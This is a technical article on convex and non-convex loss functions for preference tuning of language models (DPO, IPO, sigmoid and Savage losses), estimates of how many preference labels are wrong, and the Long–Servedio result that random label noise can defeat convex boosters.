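# Non-convex loss functions for preference tuning and their robustness to noisy labels

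## Preference tuning as a classification problem with noisy labels

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between responses instead of from responses to copy. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response is better. People and other language models supply the labels, many of which are wrong. The loss function, which training minimises, determines how much harm a wrong label does. Most common losses are convex functions of how strongly the model favours the response labelled better, so a wrong label keeps influencing the model for as long as the model favours the other response. Under some non-convex losses, this influence fades as the model favours the other response more strongly.

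HH-RLHF, a public dataset of dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, contains pairs of very different quality. In one pair, the prompt asks for a singer's home address. The response labelled as preferred refuses, and the other supplies an address. Few people would dispute that label. Another prompt asks for help setting up an outdoor running routine, and both responses only ask what kind of running or program the person wants. A third asks how to study efficiently for a test, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* that its label is reversed. In all three cases, the training algorithm receives the label as a single bit marking which response was preferred.

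### From a comparison to a margin

The usual link between quality and labels is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score, the reward r(x, y), and sets the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

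Reward modelling works in the opposite direction, inferring rewards from labels. A network assigns each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and training makes the observed labels likely by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the labelled winner and y_l the loser. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a further stage trains the language model, or policy π, to produce responses with high reward. A penalty of strength β on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, keeps the policy close to a reference model π_ref, usually its own starting point.

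Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, folds the two stages into one. The policy that solves the penalised problem has a known form: π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and subtracting one reward from the other cancels that term. What remains is the margin:

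m = β [ log π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ].

DPO replaces the reward gap with this margin and minimises log(1 + e^(−m)). The policy starts equal to the reference, so every margin starts at zero. If training makes the winner 148 times (e⁵) as probable as it was under the reference and leaves the loser's probability unchanged, the margin at β = 0.1 is 0.5. A negative margin means that the policy has moved towards the response labelled worse, relative to the reference.

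That substitution does not depend on the logistic function. In *Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO), Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) wrote the general objective as E[f(m)], the dataset average of a function f of the margin. They proved that the policy that minimises it is the one RLHF would reach with a reward model fitted under the same f. The logistic function gives DPO. The hinge, max(0, 1 − m), gives SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration), apart from a supervised term in the original algorithm. The squared error (m − 1)² gives IPO (Identity Preference Optimization). IPO's original formula, which Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use as a baseline in *ROPO*, is the squared error between the difference of log-ratios, without the factor β, and a target of 1/(2β). Doubling β in (m − 1)² and multiplying by a constant gives this formula.

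### Surrogates for counting mistakes

Tang and colleagues arrived at this general form by treating reward modelling as binary classification. The input is the pair of responses, the label is +1 or −1 according to which response won, and the prediction is the sign of the reward difference. The natural measure of error is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrongly ordered pair and 0 for a correctly ordered one. Gradient descent cannot minimize this loss because it is flat everywhere except for a jump at m = 0. A surrogate loss replaces it with a function of the margin whose slope gradient descent can use.

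Whether the stand-in is any good depends on where its minimum lies. Take responses A and B, and suppose a share p of labels favours A. At a margin of m in favour of A, the expected loss is

p f(m) + (1 − p) f(−m).

A loss is classification-calibrated if the m that minimises this expression is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it, so that the model orders the pair as most labels would. A convex f that is differentiable at zero gives a calibrated loss if its derivative there is negative. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to the policy by proving that a calibrated loss yields a reward that ranks responses as the true reward does, and that a correct ranking is enough for the tuned policy to beat the reference on average. The proof assumes unlimited data covering every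 possible pair, and no real dataset comes close to that.

Properness is a stronger condition, which requires that p itself can be recovered from the loss's minimiser. The logistic loss is proper because its best margin is log(p/(1 − p)), or about 1.39 when 80% of labels favour A. The hinge loss has its minimum at a margin of 1 whether the share is 51% or 99%, so its minimiser shows which response is preferred but not how strongly.

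| Loss (method) | f(m) | Convex | Bounded | Symmetric | Proper | Best margin when p > ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−m)) | yes | no | no | yes | log(p/(1 − p)) |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | yes | no | no | no | 1 |
| Squared (IPO) | (m − 1)² | yes | no | no | yes | 2p − 1 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | yes | no | no | yes | ½ log(p/(1 − p)) |
| Unhinged | 1 − m | yes | no | yes | no | grows without limit |
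| Ramp | max(0, min(1, ½ − m/2)) | no | yes | yes | no | 1 or more |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^m) | no | yes | yes | no | grows without limit |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^m)² | no | yes | no | yes | log(p/(1 − p)) |

"Bounded" means that the loss cannot exceed a fixed value, however wrong the margin is, and "symmetric" means that f(m) + f(−m) equals a constant K. A loss cannot be both symmetric and proper, so no row of the table is both. Under symmetry, the expected loss is (2p − 1) f(m) plus a constant, so the best margin depends only on whether p is above or below one half.

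The Savage loss is not convex, although Tang and colleagues list it among convex losses. Its value stays between 0 and 1, and a convex function on the whole real line that is bounded above must be constant. With s = σ(−m), its second derivative is 2s²(1 − s)(2 − 3s), which is negative when m is below −log 2, about −0.69. The calibration result for convex losses therefore does not cover the Savage loss, but the loss is still calibrated. It is the squared error of the predicted probability σ(m), so the margin that minimizes its expected value has the right sign.

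The slip affects how to read their experiments, which were an early test of a bounded non-convex loss in preference tuning but were not designed to study noise. They compared six losses on a summarisation task: logistic, hinge, squared, exponential, Savage and a truncated version of the squared loss. With labels from an 11-billion-parameter preference model, all six reached similar peak performance, though the squared losses peaked at β near 1 and most of the others near 10. On the original human labels, with a prompted PaLM-2 model as the judge, the six again performed roughly equally, so the non-convex loss was competitive on real data but had no clear advantage. Performance depended more on β than on the choice of f.

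### What "non-convex" refers to

Convexity here means that f is convex as a function of the margin. The margin is a complicated function of the network's billions of weights, so even the logistic loss is non-convex in the weights, and no method in the table has a general guarantee of a single minimum. Convexity in the margin carries over to the weights only for simple models, such as a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features. For any model, though, it determines how the slope of f, which scales a pair's gradient, changes as the pair's margin falls.

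Recent work also examines the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference. The KL divergence is one of the f-divergences, each defined by a generating function that is also written f. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, by Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, shows that the DPO derivation does not require this function to be convex. The paper addresses probability displacement, in which the probabilities of winner and loser both fall towards zero. Changing the divergence changes how one computes the margin from the policy's probabilities. It does not determine which loss to apply to that margin, and it is not meant to correct for wrong labels.

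### Four kinds of label error

Most work on noisy preferences assumes that each pair has a correct label and that some labels in the dataset are reversed. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of data-cleaning methods, describes a dataset as a mixture in which a share 1 − α of pairs comes from a clean distribution and a share α from a corrupted one. The kinds of error differ in which pairs are corrupted.

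With uniform random flips, every label has the same probability ε of being reversed, whatever the pair. Liang and colleagues adopt this model, and much of the theory depends on it. The assumption is stranger than it looks, because at ε = 20% one label in five is wrong even for pairs where one response is clearly terrible.

The flip rate can also depend on the label, with one rate when the first response is better and another when the second is, as happens when an annotator favours whichever response comes first. Since the order is arbitrary and swapping the responses just reverses the label, Nishimori and colleagues argue that this case reduces to uniform flips at the average error rate across pairs. If the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators never err on those but err half the time on the rest, the equivalent uniform rate is 10%. The reduction holds only if position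 is arbitrary, however, and their motivating example is an annotator who favours GPT-4 over GPT-3 regardless of quality. This annotator errs on exactly the pairs where GPT-3 wrote the better response, and shuffling the order does not change which pairs those are.

Annotators' errors depend on the pair being compared. In the mildest case, they depend on difficulty, and people mislabel close calls more often than clear ones. The Bradley–Terry model already includes these errors, because it gives the worse response a chance of winning that shrinks as the reward gap grows, and the logistic loss is the correct likelihood for them. Bias is a worse problem. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, a 2023 study of language models as graders, found that they could favour longer answers even when the extra length added no information. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased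 AI Feedback* (2026) models the general case by letting an AI judge's preference probability differ from the human one on each pair. Nishimori and colleagues name pair-dependent noise as a limit of their guarantees.

Finally, an adversary who wants to degrade the model or plant a particular behaviour may choose which labels to flip. They will flip the ones that do the most damage, so a low overall error rate is little assurance that the model is unharmed.

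Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested whether the kind of label error matters. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model, used it to label pairs of responses, and treated those labels as correct. They then corrupted the labels in three ways: uniform flips, flips more likely on close pairs, and flips caused by adding random error to each reward. When they tuned a 770-million-parameter model with DPO, the three kinds of error were about equally harmful at equal error rates. None of the three consistently favours one type of response, so the result provides little evidence about biased judges and none about adversaries.

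### How many labels are wrong

Papers on robust preference tuning commonly put the error rate at 20–40%. Liang and colleagues do so, citing Gao and colleagues among others. The table behind Gao and colleagues' figure mixes three quantities: disagreement between humans (19–37%), disagreement between AI judges and humans (15% to about 41%), and reward model errors (21–37%). The table has only one entry for disagreement between humans, which Gao and colleagues attribute to crowd workers.

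That entry comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which used 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, whom the study classed as experts. Two labellers agreed 81% of the time when neither called a tie, and 63% of the time when ties counted as a third answer. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives the range of 19–37%. The upper end therefore includes cases where one labeller saw a tie and the other a narrow winner.

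The disagreement rate also overstates each annotator's error rate. If two annotators err independently, each with probability ε, they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so 19% disagreement implies an error rate of about 11%. Wang and colleagues cite 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's labellers, which implies an error rate of about 16% by the same calculation. They also cite 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, which implies that the crowd workers err 37% of the time if the researchers are always right, or that both groups err about 25% of the time if their error rates are equal. Shared errors can make the disagreement rate understate error instead, because two annotators with the same bias agree when both are wrong.

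Wang and colleagues tried to identify bad labels directly by training ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaging the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses in each training pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of pairs, even though the models had been trained on those labels. To check this measure, they had GPT-4 relabel a validation set. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels among the 500 pairs with the highest average gaps, 54.4% where the average gap was near zero, and 16.4% among the 500 pairs with the lowest. Reward models trained only on the fifth of the data with the lowest gaps did worse than chance, and reversing those labels corrected the problem. These results are better evidence of bad labels than a disagreement rate, although GPT-4 and the reward models may make some of the same errors. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably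 Robust Model Alignment* (2025) also estimates that about 25% of labels in Anthropic's data are bad, using a robust variant of DPO called Hölder-DPO.

Some preference labels are obviously wrong. *RE-PO* (2025), which estimates the reliability of each label during training, gives an example from a version of the UltraFeedback dataset. The prompt asks for a single integer from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The response labelled as better starts with the right number but continues with a string of unrelated problems and solutions, many of them wrong. The method estimated a less than 4% chance that this label was correct. The paper's conference abstract attributes such noise to annotator mistakes, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise, and low-effort or even adversarial feedback.

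The exact noise rate matters more when noise is high. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the untuned model by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Their abstract gives the larger figure, which later papers repeat, but it applies to noise levels at or above the top of the usual estimates. Tuning still improved the model at 45% noise.

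All these estimates assume that a correct label exists. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, dispute this for judgements that depend on values, where annotators often make up a preference on the spot or have none. Removing the least consistent annotators from their data reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Using experts doesn't always solve the problem. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.087 for experts' ratings of how well responses kept to proper boundaries, so less than a tenth of the variation in scores reflected the response, and the rest came from the rater or from chance. A loss that is robust to flipped labels has no settled answer to recover on pairs like these.

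## Curvature against bounded slope: the basic tradeoff

For pairs that have a correct answer, an ideal loss would have a well-defined minimum and limit how much any one label can influence the model. Curvature provides the first and a bounded slope the second, but no function on the whole real line has both everywhere.

A loss f is strongly convex if its curvature f″ never falls below a fixed positive constant μ. It is Lipschitz if the size of its slope never exceeds a fixed constant L. *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints* (2026) includes a two-line proof that these conditions conflict. For every t > 0, strong convexity requires

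f(t) + f(−t) − 2f(0) ≥ μt².

Under the Lipschitz condition, f(t) and f(−t) each differ from f(0) by at most Lt, so the left-hand side is at most 2Lt. The two inequalities contradict each other once t exceeds 2L/μ.

If the curvature is at least μ, the slope rises by at least μ for every unit of margin, so it eventually leaves the range from −L to L. With L = 1 and μ = ¼, the logistic loss's curvature at zero, the curvature and slope bounds can both hold only on a stretch of margins at most 8 units wide.

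The conflict disappears when margins are bounded. The squared loss (m − 1)² has curvature 2 everywhere, and its slope is at most 2(B + 1) on margins between −B and B. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) uses such a bound to prove convergence for an algorithm that projects its parameters back into a ball of fixed radius at each step. Preference tuning normally has no such projection, and small changes in token probabilities can produce large margins. At β = 0.1, a margin of −5 means the two log-ratios differ by 50. If the response labelled worse is 500 tokens long and the other response's probability has not changed, each token needs to become only about 10% more probable on average.

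### What curvature provides

If the average loss has curvature of at least μ, it has exactly one minimiser, and moving a distance d away from it raises the loss by at least μd²/2. Vijaykumar (2021), in *Localization, Uniform Convexity, and Star Aggregation*, proves a version of this for weaker kinds of curvature, showing that any model whose loss on the data is nearly the lowest possible must be close to the best model.

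For a pair on which 80% of labels favour response A, the expected squared loss at margin m is (m − 0.6)² + 0.64, so moving the margin one unit from its best value adds 1 to the loss. The expected sigmoid loss is 0.2 + 0.6σ(−m), which is 0.2040 at a margin of 5 and 0.20003 at a margin of 10. It keeps falling towards 0.2 without reaching it. With the sigmoid loss, the labels therefore determine which response should win but put almost no constraint on the size of the margin.

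The logistic loss has a finite best margin here only because the labels disagree. Tang and colleagues point out that when a model can fit every label, the logistic loss drives the margins towards infinity, whereas the hinge and squared losses stop them at a finite value.

Curvature also helps keep the policy near the reference model. Early in training, when margins are small, Tang and colleagues approximate the loss as

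E[f(m)] ≈ f(0) + f′(0) E[m] + ½ f″(0) E[m²].

The term in E[m] rewards larger margins, and the term in E[m²] penalises any departure from the reference on the pairs in the dataset. The relative strength of this penalty is |f″(0)/f′(0)|, which is 1 for the squared loss and ½ for the logistic and Savage losses. It is zero for the sigmoid loss and any other smooth symmetric loss, because f(m) + f(−m) can be constant only if f″(0) = 0.

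This agrees in direction with their finding that the squared loss needed a smaller β than the logistic loss. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the exponential loss also has a ratio of 1 and did best at the larger β. Tang and colleagues also point to the tail, where the squared loss pushes large positive margins back down and the exponential loss never does.

### Curvature and statistical rates

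Curvature can also speed up learning from data. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) bounded the excess loss of classifiers that minimise a surrogate loss over n examples. Excess loss is how much worse the fitted model does on new data than the best model of its kind. A generic argument gives a bound that shrinks no faster than 1/√n. With enough curvature, the bound can shrink as fast as 1/n, so a hundred times more data can reduce it a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

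Choosing between two models means comparing their average losses, and the comparison is noisy if the difference between their losses varies a lot from one example to the next. Curvature ensures that a model with nearly the best loss makes nearly the same predictions as the best model. A bounded slope then ensures that the two models' losses are close on each example, so the noise shrinks as the fit improves. The theorem needs both properties, so it applies only to predictions within a bounded range. It also requires that the average of any two models in the class belongs to the class, which is not generally true of neural networks of a fixed size.

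For losses flatter than a quadratic, where the gain from curvature grows only as the r-th power of distance with r > 2, the best rate is n^(−r/(2(r−1))), which approaches 1/√n as r grows. Bartlett and colleagues checked these rates in simulations with up to 10,000 examples. The results matched the theory very closely at r = 1.5 and r = 2, and less closely at r = 3.5, where the theory predicts n^(−0.7).

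One term in the bound is proportional to L²/μ, where L is the loss's largest slope and μ is its smallest curvature. For the logistic loss on margins within ±B, L is σ(B) and μ is σ(B)σ(−B), so the ratio is e^B, or about 148 at B = 5 and 22,000 at B = 10. For the squared loss, it is 72 and 242. The logistic loss is convex everywhere, but its curvature is only 0.0066 at a margin of ±5 and 0.000045 at ±10, so the guarantee is weak for a model with large margins. This exponential growth is avoidable in principle. Vijaykumar describes a procedure for logistic regression that may blend the predictions of two models, and its error bound grows only logarithmically with B.

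A bound that doesn't use curvature favours the logistic loss over the squared loss. Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, derive a 1/√n bound with a term proportional to the largest slope times the largest loss. On margins within ±10, that product is 2,662 for the squared loss and about 10 for the logistic loss. The curvature argument favours the squared loss only once there is enough data for the faster rate to outweigh the larger constants.

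Low surrogate loss is also only a means to ordering pairs correctly, and it guarantees less about the ordering when the loss is curved. Bartlett and colleagues show that an excess hinge loss of 0.01 guarantees an error rate within 1 percentage point of the best possible. The same excess in squared loss guarantees only 10 points, because the bound on the excess error rate is the square root of the excess loss. A 1/n rate for the squared loss can therefore become a 1/√n rate for ordering errors, no better than the hinge loss.

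The full advantage returns if no pair has labels that split almost evenly. This condition holds when every pair has one correct answer and labels are flipped uniformly at random. At a flip rate of 20%, for example, every pair has an 80–20 split. The condition fails under the Bradley–Terry model when two responses have nearly equal rewards, because their labels then split almost evenly.

Fast rates do not require a convex loss. Bartlett and colleagues mention an earlier proof of fast rates for one non-convex loss, although minimising that loss required heuristics. *Convex and Non-Convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of fitting a logistic regression when the flip rates are known. One maximises the true likelihood of the noisy labels, which is a non-convex problem, and the other minimises a convex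 corrected loss. With few features and plenty of data, the non-convex estimator had the smaller variance.

If both labels flip at the same rate ε, the non-convex loss is −log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m)), which never exceeds −log ε, or 1.61 at a flip rate of 20%. A bounded loss can therefore be more efficient if the flip rate is known and errors do not depend on the example. Song and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, their objective has at most one stationary point, but there is no such guarantee for large neural networks.

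### How hard each loss pulls

During training, each pair contributes its gradient weight |f′(m)| multiplied by the gradient of its margin. The table gives this weight at four margins.

| Loss | m = +5 | m = 0 | m = −5 | m = −20 | As m → −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (IPO) | 8 (downwards) | 2 | 12 | 42 | grows without limit |
| Exponential | 0.0067 | 1 | 148 | 485 million | grows without limit |
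| Logistic (DPO) | 0.0067 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | tends to 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | stays at 1 |
| Unhinged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | stays at 1 |
| Ramp | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | stays at 0 |
| Sigmoid | 0.0066 | 0.25 | 0.0066 | 0.000000002 | falls to 0 |
| Savage | 0.00009 | 0.25 | 0.013 | 0.000000004 | falls to 0 |

Comparisons within a row are more informative than comparisons between rows, because the learning rate can rescale a whole row. As the margin goes from 0 to −5, the logistic weight doubles and the squared weight rises sixfold, but the sigmoid weight falls by a factor of 38.

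Convexity explains the split between the first five rows and the last three. The slope of a convex function never decreases as m increases, so a convex loss that slopes downwards at zero is at least as steep at every negative margin. Its gradient weight can level off at negative margins but cannot fall below its value at zero. The weight can therefore vanish on badly contradicted pairs only if the loss is non-convex.

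If a loss is bounded and never increases with the margin, its gradient weight must fade as the margin becomes more negative. This is because the integral of the weight over all negative margins equals the total rise in the loss over that range, which is ½ for the sigmoid loss and ¾ for the Savage loss. A fading weight does not imply a bounded loss, however. For example, log(1 + log(1 + e^(−m))) grows without limit as m becomes more negative, but its gradient weight falls roughly as 1/|m|.

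When the model favours the truly better response by a margin of 5, a flipped label under the squared loss pushes that margin down with a weight of 12. This figure overstates the damage from the flip, because a correct label would already push the margin down towards its target of 1 with a weight of 8. The flip adds only 4. Patrini and colleagues show that flipping a label changes the squared loss by 4m and the logistic loss by m, where m is the margin. Both changes are linear, so at every margin a flip shifts the slope by 4 for the squared loss and 1 for the logistic loss.

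Suppose 200 of 1,000 pairs have flipped labels, and the model favours the truly better response by 5 on every pair. Under the logistic loss, the 800 correct labels have a combined weight of 5.4 and the 200 flipped labels 199. The flipped labels supply 97% of the total weight and push the model away from the right answers. Under the sigmoid loss, they supply 20%, the same as their share of the data.

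Under the Savage loss, they again supply 97%. The Savage and logistic losses are both proper and have the same best margin, so correct and flipped labels on the same pair balance at the same margin under both. But the total weight of all 1,000 pairs is only 2.7 under the Savage loss, about as much as 11 pairs with margins of zero, whereas under the logistic loss it is as much as 408 such pairs. The Savage loss therefore weakens the pull of flipped labels relative to pairs on which the model is undecided, but not relative to correct labels on equally clear pairs.

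### Influence functions

Gradient weights describe the pull at one moment in training. Robust statistics measures the effect on the final result with the influence function. Suppose the dataset is mixed with a small share ρ of copies of one example z, and let θ(ρ) be the parameters that minimise the average loss on the mixture. The influence of z is the rate at which θ(ρ) changes as ρ rises from zero. Setting the gradient of the mixture's loss to zero and differentiating gives

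influence of z = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, both at the original minimum. For a preference pair, ∇ℓ(z) is f′(m) times the gradient of the margin. A steeper slope increases the influence and more curvature reduces it, so limiting the slope is only half of the matter.

In the simplest case, the only parameter is the margin on a single pair. If 99% of labels favour response A, the best margin is 4.60 under the logistic loss and 0.98 under the squared loss. Replacing 1% of the labels with votes for B lowers these to 3.90 and 0.96. The margin moves much less under the squared loss, despite its steeper slope, because its curvature is 2 and the logistic loss's curvature at its minimum is 0.0099. The sigmoid loss has no finite minimum here, so it has no influence function.

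An example's influence is bounded if it stays below a fixed limit however extreme the example becomes, and redescending if it eventually falls to zero. Momozaki and Nakagawa (2022), in *Robustness against outliers in ordinal response model via divergence approach*, studied regression on ordered categories, a family that includes logistic regression. They proved that maximum likelihood never has redescending influence in these models, whatever link function connects the predictors to the probabilities. Some heavy-tailed links make the influence bounded, but it then levels off at a non-zero constant. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* reports similar behavior for DPO, where a flipped pair's influence tends to a non-zero constant.

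A bounded slope does not guarantee bounded influence on a model's weights. Momozaki and Nakagawa found that, with the logistic link, an outlier can have unbounded influence on the regression coefficients, although its influence on the thresholds between categories is bounded. The slope is at most 1, but the formula multiplies it by the value of the predictor, which has no limit. In preference tuning, the formula uses the gradient of the margin instead of the predictor, and this gradient can be large when responses are long or very different. With the sigmoid loss, the slope shrinks exponentially as the margin falls, which is fast enough to cancel the gradient's growth in a linear model.

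### The price of a vanishing slope

A margin of −5 can mean that either the label or the model is wrong. Because a loss depends only on the margin, every redescending loss gives both cases the same small weight.

A loss that flattens at very negative margins can make learning from a correct label much slower when the model starts out ranking the pair wrongly. Suppose gradient descent acts directly on one margin, in very small steps and at the same learning rate for each loss. Raising the margin from −5 to 0 takes about 6 units of time under the logistic loss, 83 under the Savage loss and 158 under the sigmoid loss. Starting from −20, the logistic loss takes 21 units and the sigmoid loss takes 485 million. Under the ramp loss, the margin never moves from either starting point, because the slope is zero below −1.

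Since every margin starts at zero, a pair reaches −5 only if training on other pairs pushes it there, so its label must conflict with what the model learned from them. The label may be careless, or it may be correct but attached to a rare kind of prompt. For example, if the preferred response in most pairs complies in detail, the model may learn to favour giving out a stranger's home address. The few pairs in which the better response refuses would then have very negative margins, and a redescending loss would give little weight to the labels that could correct the mistake.

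Discounting tends to perform best in experiments with artificial flips. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) introduces GAPO, which gives less weight to pairs with fragile margins. In the paper's diagnostic tests, these pairs contained a disproportionate number of flipped labels. GAPO was more accurate than methods designed for noisy labels, both with random flips and with flips that favoured shorter responses. Because the experimenters inserted the errors, many of the pairs it discounted were mislabelled. The same rule could do worse on a dataset where most such pairs are correct but unusual.

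Some methods remove suspicious pairs entirely. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), repeated updates can lower a pair's weight from 1 to exactly zero, while clean pairs that meet the theorem's conditions keep a weight of 1. If the model's parameters stay fixed, a weight that falls below a certain threshold goes to zero at the next update and cannot recover. A correctly labeled pair whose weight reaches zero this way has no effect until training on other pairs changes the model enough to restore its weight.

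## Random label flips: how convex losses can fail and symmetric losses resist

Redescending losses resist bad labels by discounting some good ones. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much harm flipped labels do under a convex loss. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that even purely random flips can leave a classifier trained with such a loss no better than a coin toss. This can happen however much data there is, even though correct labels outnumber wrong ones on every kind of pair.

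Long and Servedio studied boosting, a family of algorithms that build a classifier as a weighted vote of simpler ones. Many boosters choose the weights by minimising a convex function of the margin, such as the exponential loss in AdaBoost or the logistic loss in LogitBoost. Long and Servedio call a function f a convex potential if it is convex, never increases, has a continuous slope that is negative at zero, and falls to zero as the margin m grows. The exponential and logistic losses both qualify. The hinge loss fails only the continuous-slope condition, because it has a corner at m = 1, and the squared loss fails because it rises beyond m = 1.

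By the theorem, for every convex potential f and every flip rate ε between zero and one half, there is a small dataset that a linear classifier can separate perfectly when the labels are clean. Minimising f on the same dataset with labels flipped at rate ε yields a linear classifier that gets half the examples wrong.

### Four points in the plane

The classifier has two weights, α₁ and α₂, and gives the point (x₁, x₂) the score α₁x₁ + α₂x₂. All the correct labels are positive, so the score is also the margin. For a small positive number γ, the dataset contains:

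- one "large margin" example at (1, 0);
- one "puller" at (γ, 5γ);
- two copies of a "penalizer" at (γ, −γ).

The weights (1, 0) classify all four correctly, with margins of at least γ. The noise then reverses each label with probability ε.

This setting resembles preference tuning when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The margin on a pair is then the same weighted sum of the differences between the winner's features and the loser's. Each point in the example can be treated as such a difference, and flipping its label reverses the sign. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) note in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* that the example works only if the classifier has no intercept, since a constant positive score would classify every point correctly. A reward difference never has an intercept, because any constant in the reward cancels.

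Suppose the loss is logistic, ε is 10% and γ is 0.01. The best margin for each point on its own would be log 9, or about 2.2. The large-margin example's score is α₁, so α₁ has to stay near 2.2, which adds only about 0.02 to the scores of the other three points. Those scores therefore depend mostly on α₂, and each unit of α₂ adds 0.05 to the puller's score and subtracts 0.01 from each penalizer's. The loss is lowest at about α₁ = 2.3 and α₂ = 18.8. This gives margins of 2.3 for the large-margin example, 0.96 for the puller and −0.16 for the penalizers, so the classifier misclassifies both penalizers, which are half the dataset.

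Weights of (220, 0) would classify everything correctly and give the three small points margins of 2.2. But the large-margin example would have a margin of 220, and its flipped labels would add 0.1 × 220 = 22 to its expected loss. Long and Servedio describe this as a choice between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses. Under the sigmoid loss, the loss on a flipped label never exceeds 1, so α₁ can grow until all four margins are large.

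The general proof is similar. For any convex potential and flip rate, Long and Servedio find a γ below 1/6 at which the minimiser has α₂ = (1 + γ)α₁. The penalizers' score, γ(α₁ − α₂), is then just below zero.

### What the theorem does not cover

γ depends on the loss and the flip rate, so the theorem does not give a single dataset that defeats every convex potential, nor does it imply that a little noise ruins every dataset. With the logistic loss and 10% flips, the minimiser misclassifies the penalizers only if γ is below about 0.057. Long and Servedio leave open whether convex boosters can tolerate flip rates that shrink with γ.

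Early stopping is one of two common forms of regularisation that do not prevent the booster from failing. Rotating the dataset puts the bad minimum on a coordinate axis, so a booster that adjusts one weight at a time reaches it in the first round.

The other is a limit on |α₁| + |α₂|, known as an L1 bound. Long and Servedio use a different dataset here, with a point at (2γ, −γ) weighted slightly more heavily than a point at (−γ, 2γ). Equal values of α₁ and α₂ classify both correctly. But if γ is small enough, every margin possible under the bound is close to zero, where the loss is almost a straight line. The booster then puts all the allowed weight on α₁, which helps the heavier point, and misclassifies the other. The same calculation works with no flipped labels, so this part of the theorem is as much about an overly tight bound as about noise. It covers only bounds fixed before the algorithm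 sees any data. Long and Servedio suspect that adapting the bound to the data would not help, but did not prove it.

They also tested boosting with simple classifiers that output only +1 or −1, a case their proof does not cover. Each of 100 datasets had 4,000 examples and 21 features, and a majority vote of the features was always right before the noise was added. With 10% of labels flipped, a loss that grows more slowly helped only a little. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss grows only linearly at negative margins.

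The theorem does not apply to some boosters, either because their potential is not convex, as in BrownBoost, or because they build branching programs instead of weighted votes.

With a linear reward, the squared loss also gives the same ordering with or without random flips, although it is convex. The weights that minimise it are the inverse of a matrix of feature products times the average of label × features. Random flips leave the matrix unchanged and multiply the average by 1 − 2ε, so every weight shrinks by the same factor and every pair keeps its order. That ordering may still be wrong, as it is on the four points with γ = 0.01 and no flipped labels, where the best weights under the squared loss are about (1.03, 11.0) and misclassify both penalizers.

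### The loss or the model?

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, start from the apparent paradox that the logistic loss fails on the four points even though it is proper. Because it is proper, its best margin for each point is log((1 − ε)/ε), which is positive whenever ε is below one half, so it should classify every point correctly. It fails because no linear function without an intercept can give all four points the same score.

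They designed a boosting algorithm that follows the same general scheme as those in the theorem but can also build decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. On Long and Servedio's data, these models predicted as well as possible with the same convex losses, while linear classifiers still did no better than chance. The result is modest on this dataset because every point has the same label probability, so a tree that predicts a single constant is already optimal.

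Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, regardless of the dataset, any classification-calibrated loss resists random flips if the model can represent every possible function. If a share p of clean labels favours response A, flipping labels at rate ε changes that share to ε + (1 − 2ε)p. The new share is on the same side of one half as p, so a model that can fit each pair separately still ranks the two responses correctly.

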